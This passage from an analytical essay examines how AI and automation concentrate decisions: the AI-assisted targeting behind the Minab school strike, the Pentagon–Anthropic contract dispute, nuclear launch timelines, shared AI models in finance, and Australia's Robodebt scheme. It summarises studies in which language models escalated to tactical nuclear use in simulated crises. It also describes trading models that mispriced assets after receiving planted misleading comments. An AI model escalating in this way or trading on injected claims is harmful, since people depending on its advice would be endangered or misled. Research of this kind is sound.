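Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI helped his staff work through large amounts of data while humans kept the final decision on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Cooper was describing formal authority, but commanders had real authority only if they knew enough about a target to notice when something was wrong with it.

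### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation and gives a detailed account of it.

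The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 the two had separate entrances and walls between them, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. So almost seven years before the strike, someone in the military had information that could have corrected the targeting error, but it didn't reach the people who chose the targets.

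The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility in 2026. Staff loaded the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

People disagree about how much AI was to blame. Former military officials blamed humans for feeding old data into the system, according to Military Times. None of these accounts suggests that an image-recognition model mistook the school for a barracks, or that an AI system ordered the strike. But the investigators told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

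These accounts are compatible. People put a wrong record into the software, and some of them may have checked it less carefully because they thought the software would check it too. Sagan's guards made less effort because they relied on other guards, but in Minab the software didn't check the record at all.

More reviewers might not have helped. A target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, but if they all start from the same record, they can make the same mistake. This is a correlated error even if no AI model caused it. The reviewers needed a second source, which the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams could have provided because their work included mapping civilian life around a target. But Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut staff across several of these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

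Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. The Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions, though the school had its own website.

The staff cuts and the government's demand for an overwhelming first attack were both human decisions, and the demand left less time to check targets. Maven made that demand easier to meet by reducing hours of work on target lists to minutes. AI therefore probably contributed to the conditions for the mistake, but it's impossible to tell from the public evidence whether the school would have survived without it. The officials describe small failures that added up rather than a single cause. They are also anonymous, and everyone who has commented has some interest in where the blame falls.

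Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, but the attack moved faster than that. If one target in a hundred had a similarly outdated record, about ten of the first 1,000 strikes would have hit the wrong place, many of them before anyone had traced the first mistake to its cause.

Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This may save lives elsewhere, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some inconsistencies.

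Public correction has been slower. In July, President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon's own report had been almost complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the November midterms, which would leave voters to choose the next Congress without having seen it. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release.

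### Who gained power?

AI lets leaders order many more strikes at short notice. A government that wants 1,000 strikes in a day needs fewer people to prepare them, and those people have little time to object if they prepare the list in minutes. If each person has a one-in-200 chance of exposing an unlawful order, at least one person in a group of 2,000 will almost certainly expose it, but in a group of 20 the chance is only about 10%.

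Maven also gave small teams, such as Army units that coordinate artillery, easy access to satellite images, which they had lacked before. The software had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year later if the growth that Palantir claims has continued. More people can therefore find and propose targets. But Maven also gives its users a shared, live view of the battlefield, so a general can see what a distant team sees and make the decision himself. Governments similarly took over decisions from their ambassadors once communication became easier. Whether power moves up or down depends on who has to approve a strike, and neither CSIS nor Probasco measures whether this has changed.

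The software's suppliers gained influence over how others decide. Palantir designs the checks that Maven runs, and after Minab the company added one that could remove targets from a list. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, and some keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters. The government remains responsible for the quality of the data, but two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users often develop a different understanding of what such tools do. All this is a good reason to ask who sets Maven's defaults, but it is not evidence that Palantir chose any target.

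The case that power shifts towards political and military leaders is the strongest, because they control the pace and the staff. Figures on how long commanders spent on each recommended target, and how many they rejected, would make it much stronger.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier's power is easiest to see when it refuses to allow some uses of its product. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Claude provided Maven's language functions. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

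Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. In January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out. The war in Iran began a day later, while Claude was still part of Maven.

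In early March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged the declarations in two courts, with opposite results.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary order for Anthropic in March and ruled for it again in August. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". The court found the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

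The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other designation, made under a broader law of 2018. The court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. It had "no quarrel" with the Californian ruling, because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

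The Pentagon mainly argues that an army can't depend on a supplier that decides which lawful missions its software will perform. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed to Anthropic's ability to change how Claude behaves. He also said one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which made him doubt the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority in Washington replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using an old one forever.

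There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Voters can remove a government that misuses the army, but they can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. The Pentagon also said it had no interest in either of the forbidden uses, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

According to the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic defends the limits by arguing that Claude isn't ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance. Its legal argument is that a company that states its limits openly is not committing sabotage. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, accused the majority of turning a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".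 Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, also thought that the law covers deception and subversion, but not honest restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The Pentagon had good reason to worry about depending on one company. Cancelling its own contract with Anthropic would not have ended that dependence, because Claude reached Maven through Palantir. But according to the Californian court, the government at first banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. That ban went well beyond what a military needs to keep its software reliable.

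Anthropic's refusal checked power much as Richardson's did in the Watergate affair. It drew public attention to the order but could not stop the government from finding somebody else. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to provide AI on classified networks. If the designation stands, the next supplier that wants to refuse will have more to lose.

Anthropic's limits also would not have protected the school in Minab. They concern weapons that attack without a human decision, while Maven prepares attacks for a human to approve.

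### Nuclear launch

Control over nuclear weapons was highly concentrated long before anyone used AI in warfare. In the United States, only the president can order their use. According to the Congressional Research Service's primer on nuclear command and control, the president doesn't need the agreement of military advisers or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. Officers should refuse a clearly unlawful order, but they would have very little time to judge whether it was unlawful.

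The president might have little time too. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take half as long. Officers must first detect the attack and brief the president, which may leave ten minutes or less to launch the US land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

The deadline is partly a choice, however. American submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, so the president could wait to see whether the warning was real and still retaliate. The country might lose its land-based missiles by waiting, but launching on a false alarm could start the war that the weapons are supposed to prevent, which makes waiting more valuable here than in almost any other decision. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, argued for giving up the option of launching on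 a warning alone because of the danger of a false alarm.

In November 1979, screens at the American air defence command falsely showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live system. Officers compared the display with the original data from satellites and radars and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had probably triggered the alarm.

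In both cases, people checked the warning against something other than the system that had produced it. AI could help with such checks by comparing sensor data faster than a person can, which might give the president a few more minutes. But if one AI system combines all the sensor data into a single assessment, and everyone who briefs the president relies on it, their agreement is little further evidence that the assessment is right. Much of the decision would then depend on how the system weighed the evidence, even though the president would still have sole formal authority.

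In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement between the two rivals was important, but it contains no means of verification. A president who approved an AI's recommendation after three minutes would still comply with it. It also doesn't specify how far AI may shape the warnings and options that reach the president.

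Researchers have used language models to simulate these decisions. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, let models run eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play 21 nuclear crises against each other. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

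We can't use these results to estimate how likely a nuclear war is. The models had only the information the researchers wrote, nobody could die, and a game built around nuclear escalation may make players more likely to escalate. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate how often a rare event happens.

The game also had no human players, so we can't tell whether people would have behaved differently. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compares models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on many choices, but the models' aggressiveness varied with the model and the instructions. This variation is a reason to distrust any single model's advice in a crisis, even if models are no more aggressive than people on average.

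In all three studies, models replaced the human decision-makers. None tested the more likely arrangement, in which a model advises a president who has ten minutes to accept or reject its recommendation.

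## Where does AI concentrate decisions in finance, and which errors can be undone?

Most financial decisions are far easier to correct than a missile strike. A fund manager who buys the wrong shares on Monday can usually sell them on Tuesday and lose only a little. But a panic can destroy a bank in two days, and officials may have only a weekend to respond.

AI could concentrate financial decisions inside a firm if fewer people manage larger portfolios. It could also concentrate them across firms if many rely on the same model or risk platform, and in government if a few officials handle a crisis using AI-prepared analysis. The evidence is strongest for firms that share a model or platform supplier, and weakest for officials in a crisis.

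### Fewer people managing more money

*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) sets out a design in which 21 AI agents each build an investment portfolio by a different method, and another agent acts as chief investment officer. One person could supervise the whole system, whereas a large investor now employs a team for this work. The paper gives no evidence that any firm has cut its staff this way. It also notes that if all the agents use one language model, the 21 methods may amount to "a single hidden bet". Conventional software does most of the calculation, so this risk is mainly in the step where the agents judge one another's portfolios.

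Firms still seem cautious about such systems. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), trading firms use the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, rather than for fully autonomous trading. These systems are hard to predict, and hard to limit in fast-changing markets. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms used AI, but only 2% of the uses they reported involved fully autonomous decisions.

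It is plausible but largely untested that AI has concentrated control inside investment firms. The amount of money managed per employee is a poor measure of this. At BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, it rose from about $390 million at the end of 2010 to about $550 million at the end of 2024. But American share prices more than quadrupled in that time, and much of BlackRock's money is in index funds, which copy a published list of shares and leave little to decide. A better measure would be the largest trade that one person can approve alone, before and after a firm adopts AI, but such figures are lacking.

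### Many firms, few suppliers

The best-known shared platform in finance is BlackRock's Aladdin. BlackRock built it in the late 1980s to measure the risk of its own bonds, and later sold access to other investors, including competitors. Aladdin records what a client owns, estimates how much those holdings would lose in events such as a rise in interest rates, and handles orders to buy and sell. In 2020, the Financial Times counted $21.6 trillion in assets on the platform from only about a third of its 240 clients.

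The clients, not BlackRock, decide what to buy with that money, and they can change many of Aladdin's assumptions. BlackRock influences them through the risk estimates they see before deciding. If Aladdin understates the risk of some kind of bond, many large investors could buy too much of it at the same time, then all need to sell when they find out.

There is little public evidence on whether Aladdin makes its clients trade alike. To find out, a researcher would have to compare its clients with similar investors who use other systems. But a shared judgement can mislead a whole market. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors around the world relied on a few rating agencies, which had given their highest grade to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

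The evidence on suppliers of AI itself is better, though incomplete. In the 2024 British survey, outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses. The three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers firms named and 44% of the model providers. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, examined how much firms rely on a few critical suppliers of generative AI and how easily they could replace them. It also drew attention to vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of the supply chain.

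Sharing a cloud provider creates different risks from sharing a model. If three banks use the same cloud provider, a failure there can stop all three from working, but each bank still makes its own lending decisions. If they use the same model to assess borrowers, they may all refuse the same people, even when the model works as intended. The 73% figure for cloud services is therefore better evidence of the risk of breakdowns than of concentrated decision-making. Recent IMF analysis of cyberattacks also emphasises breakdowns, because an attack on one shared supplier can disrupt many firms.

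Regulators have been slow to use their powers over these suppliers. British law lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party, which brings its services to banks under direct oversight. In April, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Treasury had not yet designated any company. In June, the Financial Stability Board proposed 12 practices for firms that adopt AI, covering their own governance and how they develop and use AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI*, 2026). Good governance within each firm may not help much if all the firms sensibly choose the same supplier.

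### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Common suppliers would matter less if AI traders still acted independently. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested this by repeating an experiment on herding, which is when investors ignore what they know and copy others. They replaced the original participants, 32 finance professionals in London, with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

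In each round, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act one after another. Each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and can buy, sell or do nothing. The price starts at 50 and moves after each trade.

In one version, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so traders always do best by following their own signal. The professionals did this in 46% of decisions and the models in 61%. In another version, the price reacts too slowly, so copying others is sometimes profitable. The professionals followed their signal in 51% of decisions and the models in 97%. Across both versions, the models disregarded their signal in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models bought or sold regardless of their signal, they went against the crowd.

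This is good evidence that AI can reduce herding, but the models avoided it partly by making a mistake. In most decisions, they valued the asset using only their own signal, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. For example, one model bought at 15.52 after a bad signal because it valued the asset at 30. The price was low because others had been selling, and combining that price with the bad signal gives a value of only about 7.

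A firm that wants to make money would correct this mistake, so the original result may not last once firms tune their models. When Hansen and Lee told the models in which situations copying is profitable, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version and earned about four times as much.

The models could also fail when information looked unfamiliar. When green was the bad signal and red the good one, the models did the opposite of what the signal implied in a quarter of their decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so every time, although the more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet was hardly affected. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

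Hansen and Lee looked only at imitation. Traders who never watch each other can still act alike if they reason alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and separated each decision into two parts. One part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The other part is everything else, such as reactions to recent price trends. If this other part has variance σ² for a single model and an average correlation of ρ between models, its variance for the average of N models is

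(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding more models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, the variance was 0.021 for one model, and the second term, ρσ², was 0.010. Using four models reduces the variance to about 0.013, but even a hundred can't reduce it below 0.010. As in Kim and colleagues' comparison, more capable models behaved more alike, even when different companies had built them.

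Ross and colleagues then let models trade in a simulated market. As models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The effect reversed when every model received eight comments per round claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With only models trading, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The test was severe, because the comments were unanimous and told the models to trade on the lower figure. But it shows that the same agreement between models can help or harm a market, depending on whether their information is right.

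Neither experiment shows what happens in a panic. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has tested whether AI agents rely more on what others do when markets are under stress. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which studied language models in simulated asset markets, concludes that it is hard to predict whether a price bubble will form. Real funds provide a little evidence. In 2024, the IMF reported that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed funds took more than a year. The AI funds also traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020. However, these funds are a small part of the market, and most use older forms of AI.

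Regulators can't yet see much of this in their own data. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reported that the Financial Stability Board described regulators' monitoring as at an "early stage" and listed market correlations and dependence on suppliers among the risks that are hardest to track.

### Could AI make a crisis faster?

Danielsson and Uthemann argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) that AI will make crises faster and more severe. In their model, a financial institution that faces a shock can either run, for example by selling assets and hoarding cash, or stay. Its best choice depends on what it expects other institutions to do.

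Suppose a fund gains 5 by staying if the others stay, but loses 50 if they run, because it will have to sell after prices have collapsed. Running immediately costs it 5. If q is the probability that the others run, the expected value of staying is 5(1 − q) − 50q, which is better than −5 only if q is below about 18%. The fund may therefore run even if it thinks the others will probably stay, and running gives them a reason to do the same.

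Danielsson and Uthemann think AI makes this worse because it processes information better, acts faster and often works from the same data. If every fund expects its competitors' systems to reach the same conclusion within minutes, waiting even a day is too risky for any of them. AI amplifies old weaknesses such as heavy borrowing, a shortage of cash, and uncertainty about who will bear the losses.

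Speed could also calm a market. If a shock is harmless, AI systems may recognise this from the data sooner than frightened people would, and stay in the market. Hansen and Lee's results give some reason to hope for this, but their traders had no loans to repay and couldn't go bankrupt. Danielsson and Uthemann's argument is theoretical too, and nobody has yet been able to test it on a real crisis in which AI made most of the trades.

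Bank runs have already become much faster without AI. In 2008, customers of the American bank Washington Mutual withdrew almost $17 billion in the ten days before it failed. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next. They used online banking and shared their fears in group chats and on social media.

### Who decides during the crisis?

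Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, and by Sunday evening the government had guaranteed all its deposits. The law required approval from two-thirds of the members of the Federal Reserve's board, two-thirds of the deposit insurer's board, and the treasury secretary, after consulting the president. So about ten people could make the decision, and they had to make it before markets opened in Asia.

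AI didn't cause that concentration, but it could change who prepares the decision. One model could replace the staff who estimate which banks will fail next, and everyone in the room might then rely on its forecast.

There is very little evidence that this is happening. Breeden reports that the Bank of England uses AI to help forecast economic growth and bank distress, and has given its staff AI assistants for tasks such as summarising documents. Its supervisors are also exploring whether language models can extract data. These tools could feed into a crisis decision, but there is no public case in which AI-prepared analysis settled one.

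In 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired BlackRock to value and manage about $30 billion of assets from the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. Its officials kept the right to decide, but they depended on estimates from a company that also invested in these markets. An AI supplier could gain similar influence, especially if officials had no time to get a second estimate.

If a crisis unfolds in minutes, even ten people are too slow to decide how to respond. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore consider central-bank lending that starts automatically once certain conditions are met. Whoever writes the conditions would then make the real decision. They could do this months in advance and consult many people, which would be better than deciding in a rush over a weekend. But banks that know exactly when help will arrive may take more risks, and the next crisis may not meet the conditions.

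### What a market can cancel

Two accidents show how much damage a market can repair. Both involved conventional algorithms rather than modern AI. Such algorithms follow fixed rules that programmers wrote.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what is now known as the flash crash. Traders were already nervous when an investment company started a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program sold at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. As other traders withdrew, some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

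That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash. They could do this because they had a record of every trade, buyers normally had three days to pay, and existing rules let exchanges cancel obvious errors. But an investor who had sold at half price still took the loss, because that price was not far enough from the earlier one for the trade to be canceled.

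On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, started using new software but had failed to install it on one of its eight servers, where old code began sending orders without stopping. In 45 minutes, Knight bought and sold 397 million shares in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of those stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Investors rescued the firm within days, and a competitor took over the firm the next year.

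Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. The error was irreversible for Knight, but it did little lasting harm to the public. Other traders gained much of what Knight lost, and the market kept working.

A bank run can't be undone by cancelling mistaken trades. Customers have a right to the money they withdraw, and each may be acting sensibly given what the others are doing. If the government forced them to return it, customers of every other bank would have good reason to withdraw theirs. A deposit guarantee can stop the run, but it can't bring back the bank's old owners or its customers' trust.

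Fire sales, in which investors have to sell quickly at almost any price, are similar. Suppose a fund has assets of 100 and debts of 95, which leaves 5 of its own money, and its lenders let it hold assets worth at most 20 times its own money. If prices fall by 1%, its assets fall to 99 and its own money falls to 4. It can then hold only 80, so it has to sell 19. Those sales push prices down further, which forces other funds to sell.

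In a similar case in Britain in September 2022, pension funds that had borrowed against government bonds had to sell them as prices fell, and prices fell further. The Bank of England ended the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds, but funds that had already sold at the lowest prices did not recover their losses. If a crisis spreads to the whole economy, the damage can last much longer. American unemployment took about eight years from the start of the 2008 recession to return to its earlier level.

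One firm's faulty program is much less dangerous than a judgement that many firms share. An exchange can cancel a few bad trades, and competitors can replace a firm that fails. Neither remedy works if hundreds of funds have bought the same bonds on the advice of similar models and all have to sell at once.

### Fast feedback, except on crises

Finance seems well suited to learning from mistakes because prices change every day. A model that predicts the next day's price can be checked against about 1,000 results in four years. If it does badly, the firm can find out within months and stop using it.

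Crises provide almost no such feedback. By one estimate, a typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis about once every 43 years. At that rate, someone who works in finance for 30 years has about an even chance of never seeing one in their own country. The few examples also have different causes. The 2008 crisis started with mortgages, the 2020 market turmoil with a pandemic, and Britain's 2022 turmoil with a government budget. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to be least reliable in crises because it has so few past cases to learn from.

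Good short-term results can hide the danger. Suppose a strategy earns £1 million in 99 months out of 100 and loses £200 million in the other. On average, it loses about £1 million a month. But it has a 55% chance of making money every month for five years (0.99⁶⁰), and by then the firm may have promoted the people who run it and given them more to invest. If competitors copy the strategy, they and the firm will all suffer the loss in the same month.

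Regulators try to replace the missing experience with simulations. The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on Project Logos, where language models manage portfolios in an artificial market. The project could show how such models react to one another before firms let them manage real money. But a simulation tests only the crises its designers thought of. In early 2022, the Federal Reserve's main test of large banks assumed a deep recession with interest rates near zero. Silicon Valley Bank, which was not yet subject to these tests, failed the next year largely because rates had risen.

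## What happens when a few officials govern through automated systems?

Several governments have run a benefits agency much like the invented one in the earlier examples. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare administration used software to claim money from hundreds of thousands of people, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can summon witnesses, later heard from 115 people and obtained more than 958,000 documents, so we know unusually well who decided what.

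Robodebt used simple automation, not modern AI. The software matched two sets of records, divided and subtracted. It didn't learn from data and couldn't read correspondence. The case is good evidence of what can happen when officials replace staff with software, but it doesn't show how well a language model would do the same job.

### The averaging rule

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what she earned in each fortnight, so that help arrives when her income is low. The tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The software divided this total equally among the fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, she had to prove her report was correct or repay part of her benefit. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) lists these steps.

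Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then leaves her job to study. From January to June she earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit would shrink by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$200 a fortnight. These rates are invented to keep the sums simple. She reports everything correctly.

Her 13 fortnights of work bring in A$26,000. Spread over 26 fortnights, this is A$1,000 each, and at that income her benefit would be

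500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 100

The software therefore counts A$400 of each payment as overpaid. Over 13 fortnights this adds up to A$5,200, and a 10% penalty raises the debt to A$5,720, although she owes nothing.

Centrelink, the government's welfare payment service, claimed that Deanna Amato, who had also worked for half a year and then studied, owed A$2,754. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, says Centrelink sent eight letters to an old address and never asked her employer or bank what she had earned. She learned of the debt when Centrelink took her whole tax refund. After she went to court, Centrelink recalculated the debt as A$1.48, according to The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019).

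Income averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. According to an expert report for the royal commission, summarised in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, few recipients with earnings had stable incomes. The share was below 3% for youth payments and no higher than about 10% for any payment in the study.

### What compliance officers used to do

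Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services also compared its records with the tax office's, but a mismatch only started an investigation. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how the department picked about 20,000 files a year with the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide details.

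Under the new scheme, the department planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. The number of compliance officers had limited how many people the government could pursue, and automation removed that limit. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. Thomas (2023), in *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power*, describes this as a jump from 20,000 debts a year to 20,000 a week. The commission's figures are for reviews and letters, and not every letter led to a debt, but the department was still contacting people about fifty times as fast as before.

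The department also made it hard to reach a human. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters and told compliance officers to send people back to the website. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of recipients made contact. When people didn't reply, the software averaged their income anyway. By late January 2017, it had produced debts this way for 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

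The remaining staff could see that many debts were wrong. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to warn the head of the department, but Taylor had no power to stop the debts. Thomas describes the same problem in France, where a woman's case manager agreed that software had wrongly cut off her benefits but couldn't restore them. Officials in that position still have their jobs but have lost the discretion that Lipsky described.

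IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission as writing that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Automation also saved little labour, because the website worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to answer enquiries. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but the Australian Greens' *Robodebt* page cites the commission's estimate that the scheme cost the government a net A$565 million.

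### Who decided?

Elected politicians held the formal authority. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, approved work on the idea in February 2015, and a Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March. But the officials who wrote the Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging, and they falsely stated that the scheme needed no new legislation and would not change how income was assessed.

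This is agenda control without any AI. The proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio in that budget, so the ministers had little chance to discover what the officials had left out. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had deliberately misled the staff preparing the submission. It cleared Morrison and three officials of corrupt conduct.

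Ministers also played a part. The briefing that Morrison signed in February mentioned advice that the law would have to change. He had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the officials knew that the government wanted savings. The few officials who had real authority over the method were meeting a demand from ministers.

### Five years of warnings

The government's own lawyers had questioned averaging before the scheme began, and many others did so later.

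| When | Warning | What the departments did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the social services department doubted that averaging fitted the law | Officials left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal |
| December 2016 | Journalists and welfare groups reported wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme | Officials misled him, and he reported that its rules reflected the law |
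| From 2017 | Tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them | The department corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | A law firm wrote in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible | Officials never asked for a final version |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, rejected averaging as sufficient proof | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

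Tribunal rulings didn't stop the scheme because each corrected only one debt. The department could have appealed, but losing at a higher level would have threatened the whole scheme. Nobody published the first-level decisions, so the next person with the same problem couldn't easily find out that a tribunal had already rejected income averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing important decisions.

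The department avoided a court ruling in a similar way. When a nurse called Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, government lawyers advised that averaging had no legal basis. The department recalculated her debt at zero, hoping to end the case.

Officials could point to some support for their position. In 2017 a departmental lawyer wrote that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", but the lawyer cited no law and, according to the commission, wrote under pressure. The Ombudsman's report gave ministers an answer to critics, but it relied on false explanations from the people he was investigating, so it was not an independent second opinion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It referred neither official for prosecution because much of its evidence would not be admissible in a criminal court.

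### What money could not undo

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or roughly A$2,000 each.

From 2020 it refunded this money and cancelled the remaining debts. A first class action brought victims A$112 million in 2021. The royal commission then uncovered documents that supported a stronger claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). In October 2026, Services Australia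 expected fixed payments to begin by March 2027 and individually assessed payments to begin in mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

Victims who choose a fixed payment will receive A$1,000 or A$1,750. The settlement also covers close relatives who became ill after a death that a Robodebt had contributed to. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide, and wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering.

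### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

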